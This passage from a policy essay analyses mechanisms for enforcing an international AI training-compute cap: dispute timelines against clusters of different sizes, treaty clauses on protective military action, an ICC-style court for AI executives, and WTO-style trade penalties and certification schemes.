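| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Exempt from monitoring |

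B's clarification is due after five days. If the council met that day and ordered an inspection, C would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, so they might enter on the sixth day. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have passed the limit on the third day, and one of 100,000 chips on the first afternoon. A could save time by requesting a challenge inspection at the start, but inspectors would probably still arrive too late to stop the largest cluster from passing the limit.

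Scher and colleagues would probably reply that large clusters would already be monitored. Inspectors would be on site, and even a run of 10²² FLOP would legally require their written approval. This answers most of the objection, because a company could not secretly start a forbidden run on 100,000 declared chips. The dispute procedure would mainly be needed for hidden clusters, which are likely to be smaller.

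The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 chips, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years at the faster rate. Article XI could easily deal with that. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and easier to evade. The same 16 chips could reach it with a downloaded model in about six months, or ten weeks at the faster rate. It is also unclear whether several smaller training runs on the same model would count together toward the limit.

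The difficult cases are hidden clusters of about 1,000 chips, which are small enough to escape detection by satellite and can exceed the limit in 12 to 29 days. The five-day exchange would use up a large part of that time even if A discovered the cluster on the day the run began, which is unlikely.

The first months of the agreement would be riskier. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. At their faster rate, a cluster at each of these sizes needs slightly longer than its deadline to finish a forbidden run. The schedule works much less well between these sizes, since a cluster of 900 chips could finish in 13 days but might not be monitored until day 100.

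The other case is open defiance. C could expel the inspectors, switch off the cameras and start the run on 100,000 chips. Everyone would know about the breach within minutes, so the five-day exchange would clarify little and waste time.

These are the times needed to break the rule, which takes much less computation than building a dangerous system. If a dangerous system needed 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 chips would take 29 days and 1,000 chips about eight years. The council might then act too late to prevent a breach but in time to prevent a disaster. That margin depends on the research ban holding, and nobody can say with confidence how large it is.

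The run in the test case is fairly easy to handle by comparison. Its remaining six weeks on 10,000 chips would add about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would finish far over the limit and may well be over it when A complains. The council could still order it stopped with five weeks to go.

### What the council would know

The council would have much better evidence than international courts usually get. Each state would update its register of covered clusters, including serial numbers where available, at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. For a declared site, the Technical Body would have power readings, network measurements and the operator's account of what the chips were doing. It could check that account by rerunning parts of the declared work and comparing the results.

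The low limit would also make many arguments about measurement unnecessary. The company whose 10,000 chips ran more slowly than the inspectors assumed would lose its case on either figure, because even its true total of about 6.5 × 10²⁴ is several times the MIRI limit.

Hidden sites would leave weaker evidence. Satellites and electricity records work well for detecting clusters of 10,000 chips or more. At 700 watts each, 1,000 H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts, which could easily pass for a factory's power use. For clusters this small, Scher and colleagues rely more on sales records, inspections, interviews and informants. They estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which leaves a large gap in the sales records.

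Informants may therefore be the best source. The draft forbids retaliation against them, voids confidentiality contracts that would silence them, and requires states to offer them and their families asylum.

The Technical Body must give the two leading members, the United States and China, all the information it receives or produces, and each would also run its own verification effort with its intelligence services. Other states would get what the council considers "appropriate". If A is a small country, it may have to argue its case without seeing most of the evidence, and B may have to respond to accusations based on satellite pictures it can't see. The draft sets no standard of proof for the council's finding.

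### Protective actions

Article XII allows any party to take "protective actions" against a state or group if there is credible evidence that it is building ASI in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions can include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres, and may target states that never joined.

The article allows force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. It must publicly state its target and the conditions under which it will stop, though it may delay the statement for security reasons. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it.

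Two features weaken these restraints. States need not try the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would include almost any case involving a large cluster, since one can cross the limit in hours. States also need no ruling from the council before they attack. Scher and colleagues hope that Article XI is fast enough for states to wait for a decision, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

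The council would review every protective action afterwards. If it found an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could impose the same measures as for any other violation. A state could also complain of misuse under Article XI. Neither article requires an attacker to pay for a data centre it destroyed by mistake.

The review has the same voting problem as the original accusation. Suppose the United States bombs a Chinese data centre and says the strike met the conditions of Article XII, but China disagrees. The council cannot reach consensus, so it makes no finding. China can then argue that its promise not to retaliate never applied. The safeguard against escalation would therefore be weakest in a conflict between the two council members, where escalation would be most dangerous. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, a majority could decide the question,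 and the council would report to a conference of all the parties.

International law gives Article XII limited support. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept force against a danger that may develop later. The traditional test for striking first comes from an exchange between the United States and Britain over the steamer *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires an overwhelming need that leaves no time for deliberation.

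Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says self-defence may require pre-emptive action against ASI. But training a model is not an armed attack, and the company's government may have no plan to attack anyone. The threat comes from what the finished system might do, perhaps against its owner's wishes. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A lawyer for the attacking state would have to argue that ASI differs because the victims could not respond after the attack began. The argument is serious if one accepts the draft's risk estimates, but it would extend the law considerably.

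Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges that became public in 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases are evidence that powerful states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes. Other governments argued that the bombings were unlawful, however, so the cases are poor evidence that the law permits such force.

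Consent offers a better legal basis, at least against members. A state may allow foreign forces to operate on its territory, and by joining the agreement C would arguably have done so in advance. The African Union's founding treaty similarly gives the union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. However, that right requires a decision by the union's assembly, while Article XII lets a single government decide. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given in advance still counts if the government objects at the time of the intervention.

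A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties anyway. Without Security Council approval, bombing a non-member's data centre would probably be illegal whatever Article XII provides. Sanctions and asset freezes are much easier to justify, because international law lets states respond to some breaches with countermeasures that do not involve force. Computer sabotage may or may not count as force, depending on how much damage it does.

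A cheaper way to gain time would be to make the operator comply first and argue later, as the European Union does with companies that challenge a decision. After a plausible complaint, the operator would have to switch off its chips until inspectors had checked the site. At the rental price assumed earlier, leaving 10,000 chips idle for five days would cost $2.4 million. A yearly limit on complaints would make the rule harder to abuse. Force would then be a response to an operator's refusal to switch off, which is far better evidence of bad intent than a large electricity bill.

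### Interested states or independent judges

A council of states has advantages over a court. Its members have intelligence services, and they might share secrets with each other that they would never give to a panel of foreign judges. They can meet within hours. Most importantly, they can enforce their decisions, because the council's two members already control much of the world's trade and computing power. A court that ruled against a company in a small country would have to ask powerful states for help.

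The council's lack of impartiality is most serious when a member is accused, but it affects other cases too. Most leading AI companies are in the United States and China. If a firm in a third country exceeded the limit, the governments of its main competitors would decide its case. They might also trade findings for concessions in unrelated disputes, such as those over tariffs or Taiwan. A judge would at least have to explain why two similar training runs led to different rulings.

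Excluding the accused state from the vote would not solve the problem in a council of two, because its chief rival would then decide alone. A larger council would help, and so would deciding the facts separately from the response. Because the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limit aims at ASI, a finding of breach depends mostly on how large the run was and whether anyone had approved it. A small panel of independent judges and engineers could probably decide both questions within days if it had the monitoring data.

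The council could then choose the measures. Under the World Trade Organization's voting rule, neither the United States nor China could block a finding alone, though each could still block the punishment and might well do so. But other states would have an impartial answer on whether the run had broken the agreement, and a state that used force contrary to the panel's finding could not plausibly claim to be enforcing the rules.

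### Leaving the dispute to negotiation

The compute-cap treaty that Miotti drafted in 2023 bans training at the same level, 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulates systems above 10²¹, but it has almost no procedure for disputes. Article XII tells the states concerned to negotiate or to use other peaceful means under Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as mediation, arbitration or courts, but both sides must agree on the method. The article sets no deadline, so B could negotiate for six weeks while the company finished its run.

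The treaty also requires State A to report its suspicions to the Security Council, but a veto could block action there. The treaty does not authorise states to use force on their own, which avoids the legal problems of protective actions but leaves A very few options if talks fail.

Negotiators would also have more to argue about under Miotti's treaty. It bans AGI and ASI themselves as well as large training runs, so they would again face the problem of defining AGI and ASI. The treaty also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so B could claim that few of the company's operations count. The MIRI draft closes this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

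One provision of the 2023 treaty would help any tribunal by requiring each state to prepare an emergency plan and regularly test that it can halt a training run before or immediately after the run crosses the limit. C would then know how to shut down the data centre quickly, although the dispute clause would not oblige it to do so.

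## Prosecuting developers on the model of the International Criminal Court

Under the MIRI draft, State A would have to accuse two governments of something that a company was doing. Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, addresses this mismatch in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a February 2025 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. He notes that proposals for enforcing limits on AI have mostly drawn on arms control, whose agencies deal with governments. But private firms are likely to do most AI development, so a worldwide compute cap would have to restrain companies and individual researchers. He therefore recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC), which he considers the leading international mechanism for enforcing obligations on individuals.

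The ICC tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It is separate from the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The ICC opened in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Its member states elect 18 judges for nine-year terms, and an independent prosecutor brings the cases.

Pearce wants treaty drafters to borrow some of the International Criminal Court's rules and learn from its disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy. He does not propose giving the court jurisdiction over AI, which he thinks is politically improbable. He also concedes that it tries individuals while the likely offenders in AI are corporations, that the crimes it tries may seem far more heinous than exceeding a limit on development, and that it attracts frequent criticism even for its existing work. The penalties he has in mind resemble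 those in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines for prohibited AI systems of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €1.4 billion, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than €35 million.

### What Pearce would borrow

Under the rule of complementarity, the ICC may take a case only if the states that could try it are doing nothing, or are unwilling or genuinely unable to try it. A state counts as unwilling if it holds a sham trial to protect the suspect, and as unable if its courts have collapsed. In 2013 the judges left the case against Libya's former intelligence chief to the Libyan courts but kept the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the former leader's son, partly because the government could not get him from the militia that held him.

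For AI, this would give State B's regulators and courts the first chance to punish the company. It would keep the international court's workload small and might make the treaty easier to sign. But B might want its company to win, fine it only €1 million and let it keep the model. That is a more likely problem than the collapse of B's courts. The ICC mainly tests whether national proceedings are genuine, so drafters who wanted to catch penalties that are too light would have to write a test for them.

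Pearce also points to Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which requires members to arrest and surrender suspects, search premises, seize documents, help question witnesses and freeze assets when the court asks. An AI case might involve chips in one country, engineers in another and a head office in a third. Pearce warns that even a demanding enforcement mechanism could be ineffective if it cannot compel third parties to help.

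Part 9 lets a state withhold material whose disclosure would damage its national security, which is a large exception where AI is concerned. B and C would probably invoke it often. If a member refuses to help, the judges can report it to the Assembly of States Parties, the members' annual meeting, which has no power to fine anyone. In the case against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, the prosecutor wanted bank and telephone records that only Kenya could supply. The case collapsed in 2014, and the judges reported Kenya to the Assembly two years later.

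Pearce wants international oversight mainly to close what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company breaks the limit in one country and then earns money from the model in another. Suppose a company trains a model in State C, where enforcement is weak, and sells access to customers in State D. State D's regulator can test the finished product, but testing does not show how many FLOP went into it, and Pearce thinks it unreasonable to expect each country to review a company's work everywhere the company operates. An international body could investigate once and give every member the result. This is a good argument for shared findings of fact but not particularly for a criminal court, since an inspectorate could make the finding and State D could then fine the company or refuse it a licence.

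### The test case before a criminal court

The ICC would have to reject A's complaint, because no crime in the Rome Statute covers training a large model. The treaty could instead create an AI court modeled on the ICC and make it a crime to knowingly order a training run above the limit.

A could refer the matter to the prosecutor without having suffered any damage. The prosecutor could also open a case without a state's complaint if the judges agreed, perhaps after a tip from an engineer, and A would then not have to accuse B. The defendants would be people such as the company's chief executive and its head of training. The ICC has jurisdiction when the crime takes place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national, so under the same rule it would be enough for either B or C to have joined. A state's absence would also be less of an obstacle than Albania's was in *Monetary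 Gold*, since the judges would be deciding only whether individuals were guilty.

This procedure could take too long to stop a training run. When the ICC's prosecutor opens an investigation in this way, any state with jurisdiction has a month to reply that it is investigating the case itself, and the prosecutor must then defer to that state unless the judges decide otherwise. The Philippines sent such a reply in November 2021 about the killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's anti-drug campaign, and the judges did not let the prosecutor resume until 14 months later. State B could reply in the fourth week, and the training run would finish two weeks later.

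An arrest warrant might also come too late. The ICC's judges took 25 days to approve the warrant for Duterte and six months to approve the one for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Even a prompt warrant for the chief executive would leave the chips running unless C seized them as evidence. The AI court would need the power to shut down the data centre while investigators worked. Complementarity could then entitle B to try its own executives first, but it would not apply to the shutdown.

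Criminal trials also demand more proof. The judges would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the run exceeded the limit and that the accused executive knew it would. A dispute over how fast the chips had run would probably end in an acquittal if nobody produced the training logs, and the accused could not be made to produce them. Defendants at the ICC may stay silent, and the judges may not hold their silence against them. Under the MIRI draft, an operator that cannot show its work is lawful must shut down. That rule is sensible for a data centre, but few lawyers would accept it as grounds for imprisoning someone.

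### A crime that does not exist and a defendant the court cannot try

The Rome Statute might not apply even if a reckless training run killed many people. It generally requires that the accused intended the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An executive who trained a model despite believing it had a one in ten chance of causing mass deaths would be reckless, but recklessness is usually not enough for a conviction. Crimes against humanity also require an attack on civilians that furthers the policy of a state or organisation.

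The ICC's members could add a crime covering AI development. Two-thirds of them would have to approve the amendment and states would then have to ratify it, as Infokava explains in *ICC under US sanctions*, and the new crime would bind only the members that accepted it. This could take many years. The Rome Statute listed aggression as a crime in 1998, but the members did not agree on a definition until 2010, and the court could not try it until July 2018, according to the ICC's fact sheet *The Court Today* (2024). To reach agreement on aggression, the members exempted nationals of non-member countries. A similar exemption for AI would cover most American and Chinese executives, and therefore most of the people who run leading AI companies.

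The court was nearly given jurisdiction over companies when it was founded. At the Rome conference in 1998, France proposed letting it try corporations as well as people. During the negotiations, France narrowed the proposal to private, profit-seeking companies. The court could have convicted a company only after convicting someone who controlled it and had acted on its behalf. The penalties would have included fines and the forfeiture of profits. Many countries' laws did not recognise corporate crime, and their delegates asked how complementarity could work if their own courts could not try a company first. France withdrew the proposal when time ran out.

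An AI treaty could hold companies liable even in countries whose law has no corporate crime. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, adopted a year before the Rome Statute, requires each party to hold companies liable for bribing foreign officials, but lets parties without corporate criminal liability use civil or administrative fines instead. There is also a small precedent for convicting a company in an international court. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, set up with UN backing to try a political assassination, fined a Beirut newspaper company €6,000 for contempt after the paper published details of confidential witnesses.

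Trying executives has a longer history. American military tribunals at Nuremberg convicted 13 managers of the chemical company IG Farben in 1948, mostly for plunder and the use of slave labour. Arresting them was easy because foreign armies occupied Germany after its defeat. B's executives, by contrast, would have the protection of a government that may well regard their work as vital to its security.

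### The court's record

By early 2026 the ICC had issued more than 60 arrest warrants, and 32 suspects were still at large, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*. It had held a little over 20 people in custody. In about 24 years, the court had convicted 13 people and acquitted four. Only seven of the convictions were for international crimes, an average of one every three and a half years, and the rest were for interfering with witnesses.

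All seven of those people had belonged to rebel groups or militias, and none had a powerful government defending them. The court has had much less success against people with that protection. Besides the Kenyan cases, JusticeInfo's *The International Criminal Court* lists that of Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's former president, whom the Sudanese army arrested in 2019 but has never handed over. The court has no police, so it depends on governments to make arrests. Tajikistan, then a member, twice received Vladimir Putin despite a 2023 warrant that obliged it to arrest him.

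The case of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, is the main evidence that an international court could eventually try developers whose governments protect them. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the court kept its jurisdiction over earlier crimes, and in March 2025 a later government sent Duterte to The Hague. His trial opened on 30 November 2026. An AI executive whose government refused to surrender them could not be certain that the next government would also refuse. However, a trial that begins 20 months after the arrest would come too late to stop a training run and could only punish those responsible for it.

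### Non-members and American sanctions

The United States, China and Russia do not belong to the ICC. In 2020 its prosecutors declined to open a case over China's treatment of the Uyghurs because they lacked jurisdiction, according to The New Republic's *Trump Threatens to Take on the ICC With Xi and Putin*. The Security Council can refer crimes in a non-member state to the court, but any of the three countries could veto a referral. A court with the same rules could not prosecute a Chinese company that trained its model in China.

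An American company that rented a data centre in a member state would fall under the court's jurisdiction, because the crime would take place on a member's territory. The United States strongly objects to this rule, but it matters for AI because without it a company could avoid prosecution by hiring its executives from non-member states, wherever it put its chips.

The American response has become much harsher since President Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025. The United States first sanctioned 13 judges and prosecutors individually, then sanctioned the whole court on 9 October 2026. The ICC called this an assault on the rule of law. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump would never allow the court to prosecute Americans. A licence lets people continue most routine dealings with the court until 7 April 2027. The State Department has presented these six months as time for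 the court's members to address American concerns, according to *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026).

The sanctions can close bank accounts, block digital services and bar people from entering the United States. They also frighten banks elsewhere that depend on access to the American financial system, as Human Rights Watch points out in *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). The court has replaced its Microsoft software with open-source programs and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries early. An AI court would find this pressure even harder to withstand, since it would probably need American chips and cloud services to check what a company had trained.

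Some members seem ready to compromise. Diplomats have discussed removing the court's power to try sitting heads of state, and media reports describe proposals to curb its jurisdiction over nationals of non-members. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), a briefing for the Assembly's session that began on 30 November, counted seven countries that had decided to leave within a year, though it did not attribute all these decisions to American pressure. In July, the members also removed the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct.

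On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders jointly declared that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", as The Insider reported in *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt “peace declaration”* (2026). The declaration is not binding, but in it the United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, said they want such courts to be limited by state consent. A new court with power over those companies' executives would need more authority than the ICC has.

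### Whether rare trials could still deter

A supporter of prosecution could reply that the court need not try many people. The threat of prison could deter executives more than fines, which a company's shareholders pay. Even a warrant that was never executed would make it risky for an executive to visit customers, investors or family in a member state. Putin, who was under an ICC warrant, stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, which would have had a duty to arrest him. A warrant could restrict the head of an AI company more, since they probably need to travel more than he does.

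Research on the ICC gives this reply some support. A 2016 study of civil wars by Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found that governments killed fewer civilians after joining the court, and that rebel groups who wanted international legitimacy also seemed to respond to the court. But states that join may already be less inclined to kill civilians, so the court's effect is hard to isolate. Like the rebel groups who wanted legitimacy, company executives need a good reputation, in their case to raise money and hire people.

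Evidence from ordinary crime is less encouraging. Criminologists have fairly consistently found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, and that likelihood is low when trials are rare. A 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found the most consistent effects where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. None of this research concerns people who think they are racing a rival to the most valuable technology in history. Someone who believes that a worse company will otherwise build AGI first may accept a small risk of prison.

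Deterrence might work better on engineers than on chief executives. A large training run needs dozens of skilled engineers, most of whom would gain little from breaking the law and could easily find another job. If enough of them refused, the chief executive's willingness to risk prosecution would not matter much. But liability for engineers would give anyone who had already helped a reason to keep quiet. Competition authorities deal with the same problem in price-fixing cases by offering immunity to the first participant who reports the cartel, and an AI court could copy this.

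The sanctions on the ICC also provide some evidence about the effect of personal penalties. The court's judges and prosecutors have lost bank accounts and the right to enter the United States, but the court has continued its cases. Organisations that deal with it have been quicker to give way. A partner in a project to provide medical care to victims withdrew because of the sanctions, delaying the project by more than a year. People who believe in their work may endure considerable personal hardship, while a business that could lose its bank or largest market has strong reasons to comply before anyone goes on trial.

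## Rulings enforced through trade

Some writers would enforce AI limits through trade, because a government that refuses to surrender its companies' executives may still want to sell things abroad. If a country let its companies break the rules, other countries would stop buying its AI products and stop selling it chips. They could do this through the customs and export-licensing offices they already run, without a police force or army. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has settled disputes on roughly this basis since 1995, which provides a long record for judging the idea.

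### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Civilian AI here means everything except the systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. The organization would agree on minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. It would normally leave oversight of companies to the national regulators.

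As one version of the standards, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country require three kinds of licence:

- **For models:** anyone training a frontier model above a set amount of computation, for instance 10²⁴ FLOP, would first send the regulator details of the data, hardware and training procedure.
- **For companies:** firms that train with large amounts of computation would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have obeyed the rules before.
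- **For data centres:** operators with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

The MIRI draft would ban a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas this scheme would let it go ahead with a licence.

The organization would avoid dealing directly with companies, mainly to protect their trade secrets from foreign inspectors. A country too small to run its own AI regulator could ask the organization to monitor its firms, but the country would still have to impose the penalties itself.

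Trager and colleagues base the design on aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short. Governments can also act quickly on their own. In 2015 the United Kingdom stopped flights to Sharm el-Sheikh within days of the crash of a Russian airliner that had taken off from there.

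### Losing the certificate

Certified countries would ban imports of an uncertified country's AI products and of goods made anywhere with the help of its AI. They could also stop exporting chips, models and other inputs to that country.

Sanctions usually need some government to take the lead and bear the cost, so each government hopes another will. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Every member would have to write them into domestic law, and they would then apply automatically. A government that wanted to spare an ally would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, others might follow until the bans became voluntary or the agreement collapsed.

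The audit would in effect be the ruling, since Trager and colleagues do not describe a hearing before a country loses its certificate or an appeal afterwards. The lack of either matters more than it would if only one company were penalized, because one firm's breach could cost every AI firm in State B its foreign customers. The other firms would have a strong reason to press their government to act, which is part of the scheme's purpose. But the auditors might hesitate to punish a whole industry for one training run.

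The import ban would also be difficult to enforce. Nothing in a finished car reveals which model helped to design its brakes. Forestry certifiers deal with a similar problem by tracking wood through every owner from forest to shop, but software is much easier to copy and relabel than a log. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) assumes that people will get around any single control, and recommends combining compute thresholds, limits on what users can ask a model, and checks on who uses it through the cloud.

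The evidence from other industries is encouraging but weak. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the standards on money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they note that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has declined. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in traffic, but better aircraft must account for much of that. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims and that trade and finance treaties are the main exception. Those treaties mostly regulate trade and finance themselves, so their success is weaker evidence that a trade penalty would stop a training run.

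No government has set up such an organization. The closest thing to one was the American "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many AI chips most of them could buy. The United States alone assigned the tiers, so a country that objected had to negotiate with Washington. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that some version of the tiers was still the best option.

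### Bayer's bottleneck

Judit Bayer, a legal scholar in Budapest, wants an international organisation led at first by the European Union. Bayer (2025) argues in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* that states disagree too much about rights, privacy and jobs to regulate AI as a whole, but could all agree to prevent a catastrophe. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* therefore limits the organisation's mandate to disasters from AGI, autonomous AI and the misuse of frontier systems. States, companies, researchers and civil society would all have seats, and a rapid-response unit could meet within hours.

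Bayer borrows the WTO's idea of a binding legal system backed by economic pressure, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's idea of monitoring a dangerous technology and escalating serious cases. She also concludes from the existing organisations that bodies with real powers tend to become political and slow. To counter this, she would let states veto the basic standards but not individual enforcement decisions. Those affected could appeal, though she does not specify to whom.

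She mainly concludes that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls a bottleneck. Her example is the WTO's power to levy trade sanctions, though the WTO only authorises its members to retaliate. She doubts that chips would work as the bottleneck for AI, because strict controls encourage smuggling, as the American ban on alcohol did in the 1920s. She would instead regulate application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. The organisation would keep a register of APIs for high-risk models. A company that broke the rules could lose its registration, and its users could lose their access.

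This might work fairly well against a company that sells a dangerous model to the public. It would do nothing about the test case for six weeks, because a model in training has no customers to disconnect. It also would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as Bayer acknowledges. That gap already matters, since one of the OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face had not been released.

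Another 2026 proposal, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, suggests using trade as a reward. The United States would lift its limits on China's access to chips if both countries agreed to slow AI development. The plan has no body to rule on breaches, but its reasoning also applies to trade penalties. A country has little reason to comply if it expects to be denied chips either way, so a treaty would have to guarantee that restrictions end when the breach does.

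### How the WTO settles a dispute

A WTO case begins with consultations between the two governments. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant may request a panel, usually of three independent experts. The accused government can block the first request but not the second. Brazil filed a complaint over American tariffs on 27 July 2026 and held talks with the United States on 25 September. The United States blocked its first request for a panel on 24 November. Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026) gives 17 December as Brazil's next opportunity to request a panel, which the United States could no longer block alone.

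The panel hears both sides and reports on whether the measure breaks WTO rules. Either side may appeal on points of law. A government that loses gets a reasonable time to change its law, and if it doesn't, the two sides may agree on compensation. If they can't agree, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the value of the trade the winner has lost. If tariffs on goods would be ineffective, the winner can sometimes retaliate in other areas, for instance by suspending the loser's patents and copyrights.

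The rules aim for a decision within nine months of the panel's creation, or 12 with an appeal. The Cato Institute (2019) gives the example of a dispute over American duties on Korean washing machines, which took more than four years from the first request for talks to the deadline for compliance:

| Stage | Time under the rules | Washing machines case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for talks to creation of panel | Normally at least 60 days | 146 days |
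| Creation of panel to its report | Up to 9 months | 779 days |
| Appeal | Up to 90 days | 141 days |
| Time to comply | Normally up to 15 months | 15 months |

The United States missed the deadline. In February 2019, five and a half years after the case began, arbitrators set Korea's retaliation at about $85 million a year. Lester (2019), a trade lawyer, complained that such delays give governments a "free pass" of three years or more to break the rules.

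Even so, the system worked better than most international courts. In a brochure for its twentieth anniversary, the WTO claimed that members complied with about 90% of rulings. About half of the nearly 500 disputes up to then had ended in talks, without a panel. The WTO is not a neutral judge of its own success, but governments would not have kept bringing cases if the rulings had been worthless.

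### How one member stopped the appeals

The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. New appointments required consensus among all WTO members. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and when two members' terms ended in December 2019, only one member remained, too few to hear an appeal.

Governments can still appeal a panel's report, and the report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. The loser can therefore suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court that cannot hear the case, which lawyers call an appeal "into the void". Governments had filed 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

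The United States argues that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating rights and obligations that members had never accepted. In October 2026, the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The following month, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start appointments to the body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that this was the 102nd attempt and that the United States refused again.

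In 2020 a group including the European Union, China and Brazil agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. The arrangement had 61 members in 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. It has arguably also discouraged members from filing appeals with the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. But it binds only its members, and the United States has not joined.

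The rest of the system still functions. Members had filed 55 new cases by October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and some losing members accept panel rulings without appealing. Reform is slow, and a two-day WTO General Council meeting in October ended without decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

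The United States did all this simply by withholding its consent to new judges, without leaving the WTO or openly defying a judgment. The drafters of an AI tribunal could prevent a repetition fairly easily on paper, by having judges elected by majority vote, keeping them in office until they are replaced, and making the first ruling final whenever no appeal court is sitting. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final. Persuading a powerful state to give up a veto that has proved so useful would be harder.

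### The national-security exception

WTO rules generally forbid members from banning imports or exports, or from treating one member worse than another. A country that blocked State B's AI products would need an exception, and Trager and colleagues think at least two could apply.

The first allows measures necessary to protect life or health. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. It also considers whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect trade controls based on agreed international standards to pass this test if they reduce the risks. However, the government would have to show that banning B's software made people safer, even though the model would still exist.

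The second covers any action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Governments would probably prefer this one, because it leaves more to their judgment and they already treat advanced chips as a security matter. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American limits on chip exports, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

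The security exception for goods is narrower than this wording suggests. It covers duties under the UN Charter, nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, and action taken in a war or other emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed, and decided that one did. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because the situation was not grave enough. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, so the ruling did not take effect. A peacetime ban on AI imports might therefore fail the legal test, but a government could keep the ban by appealing in the same way.

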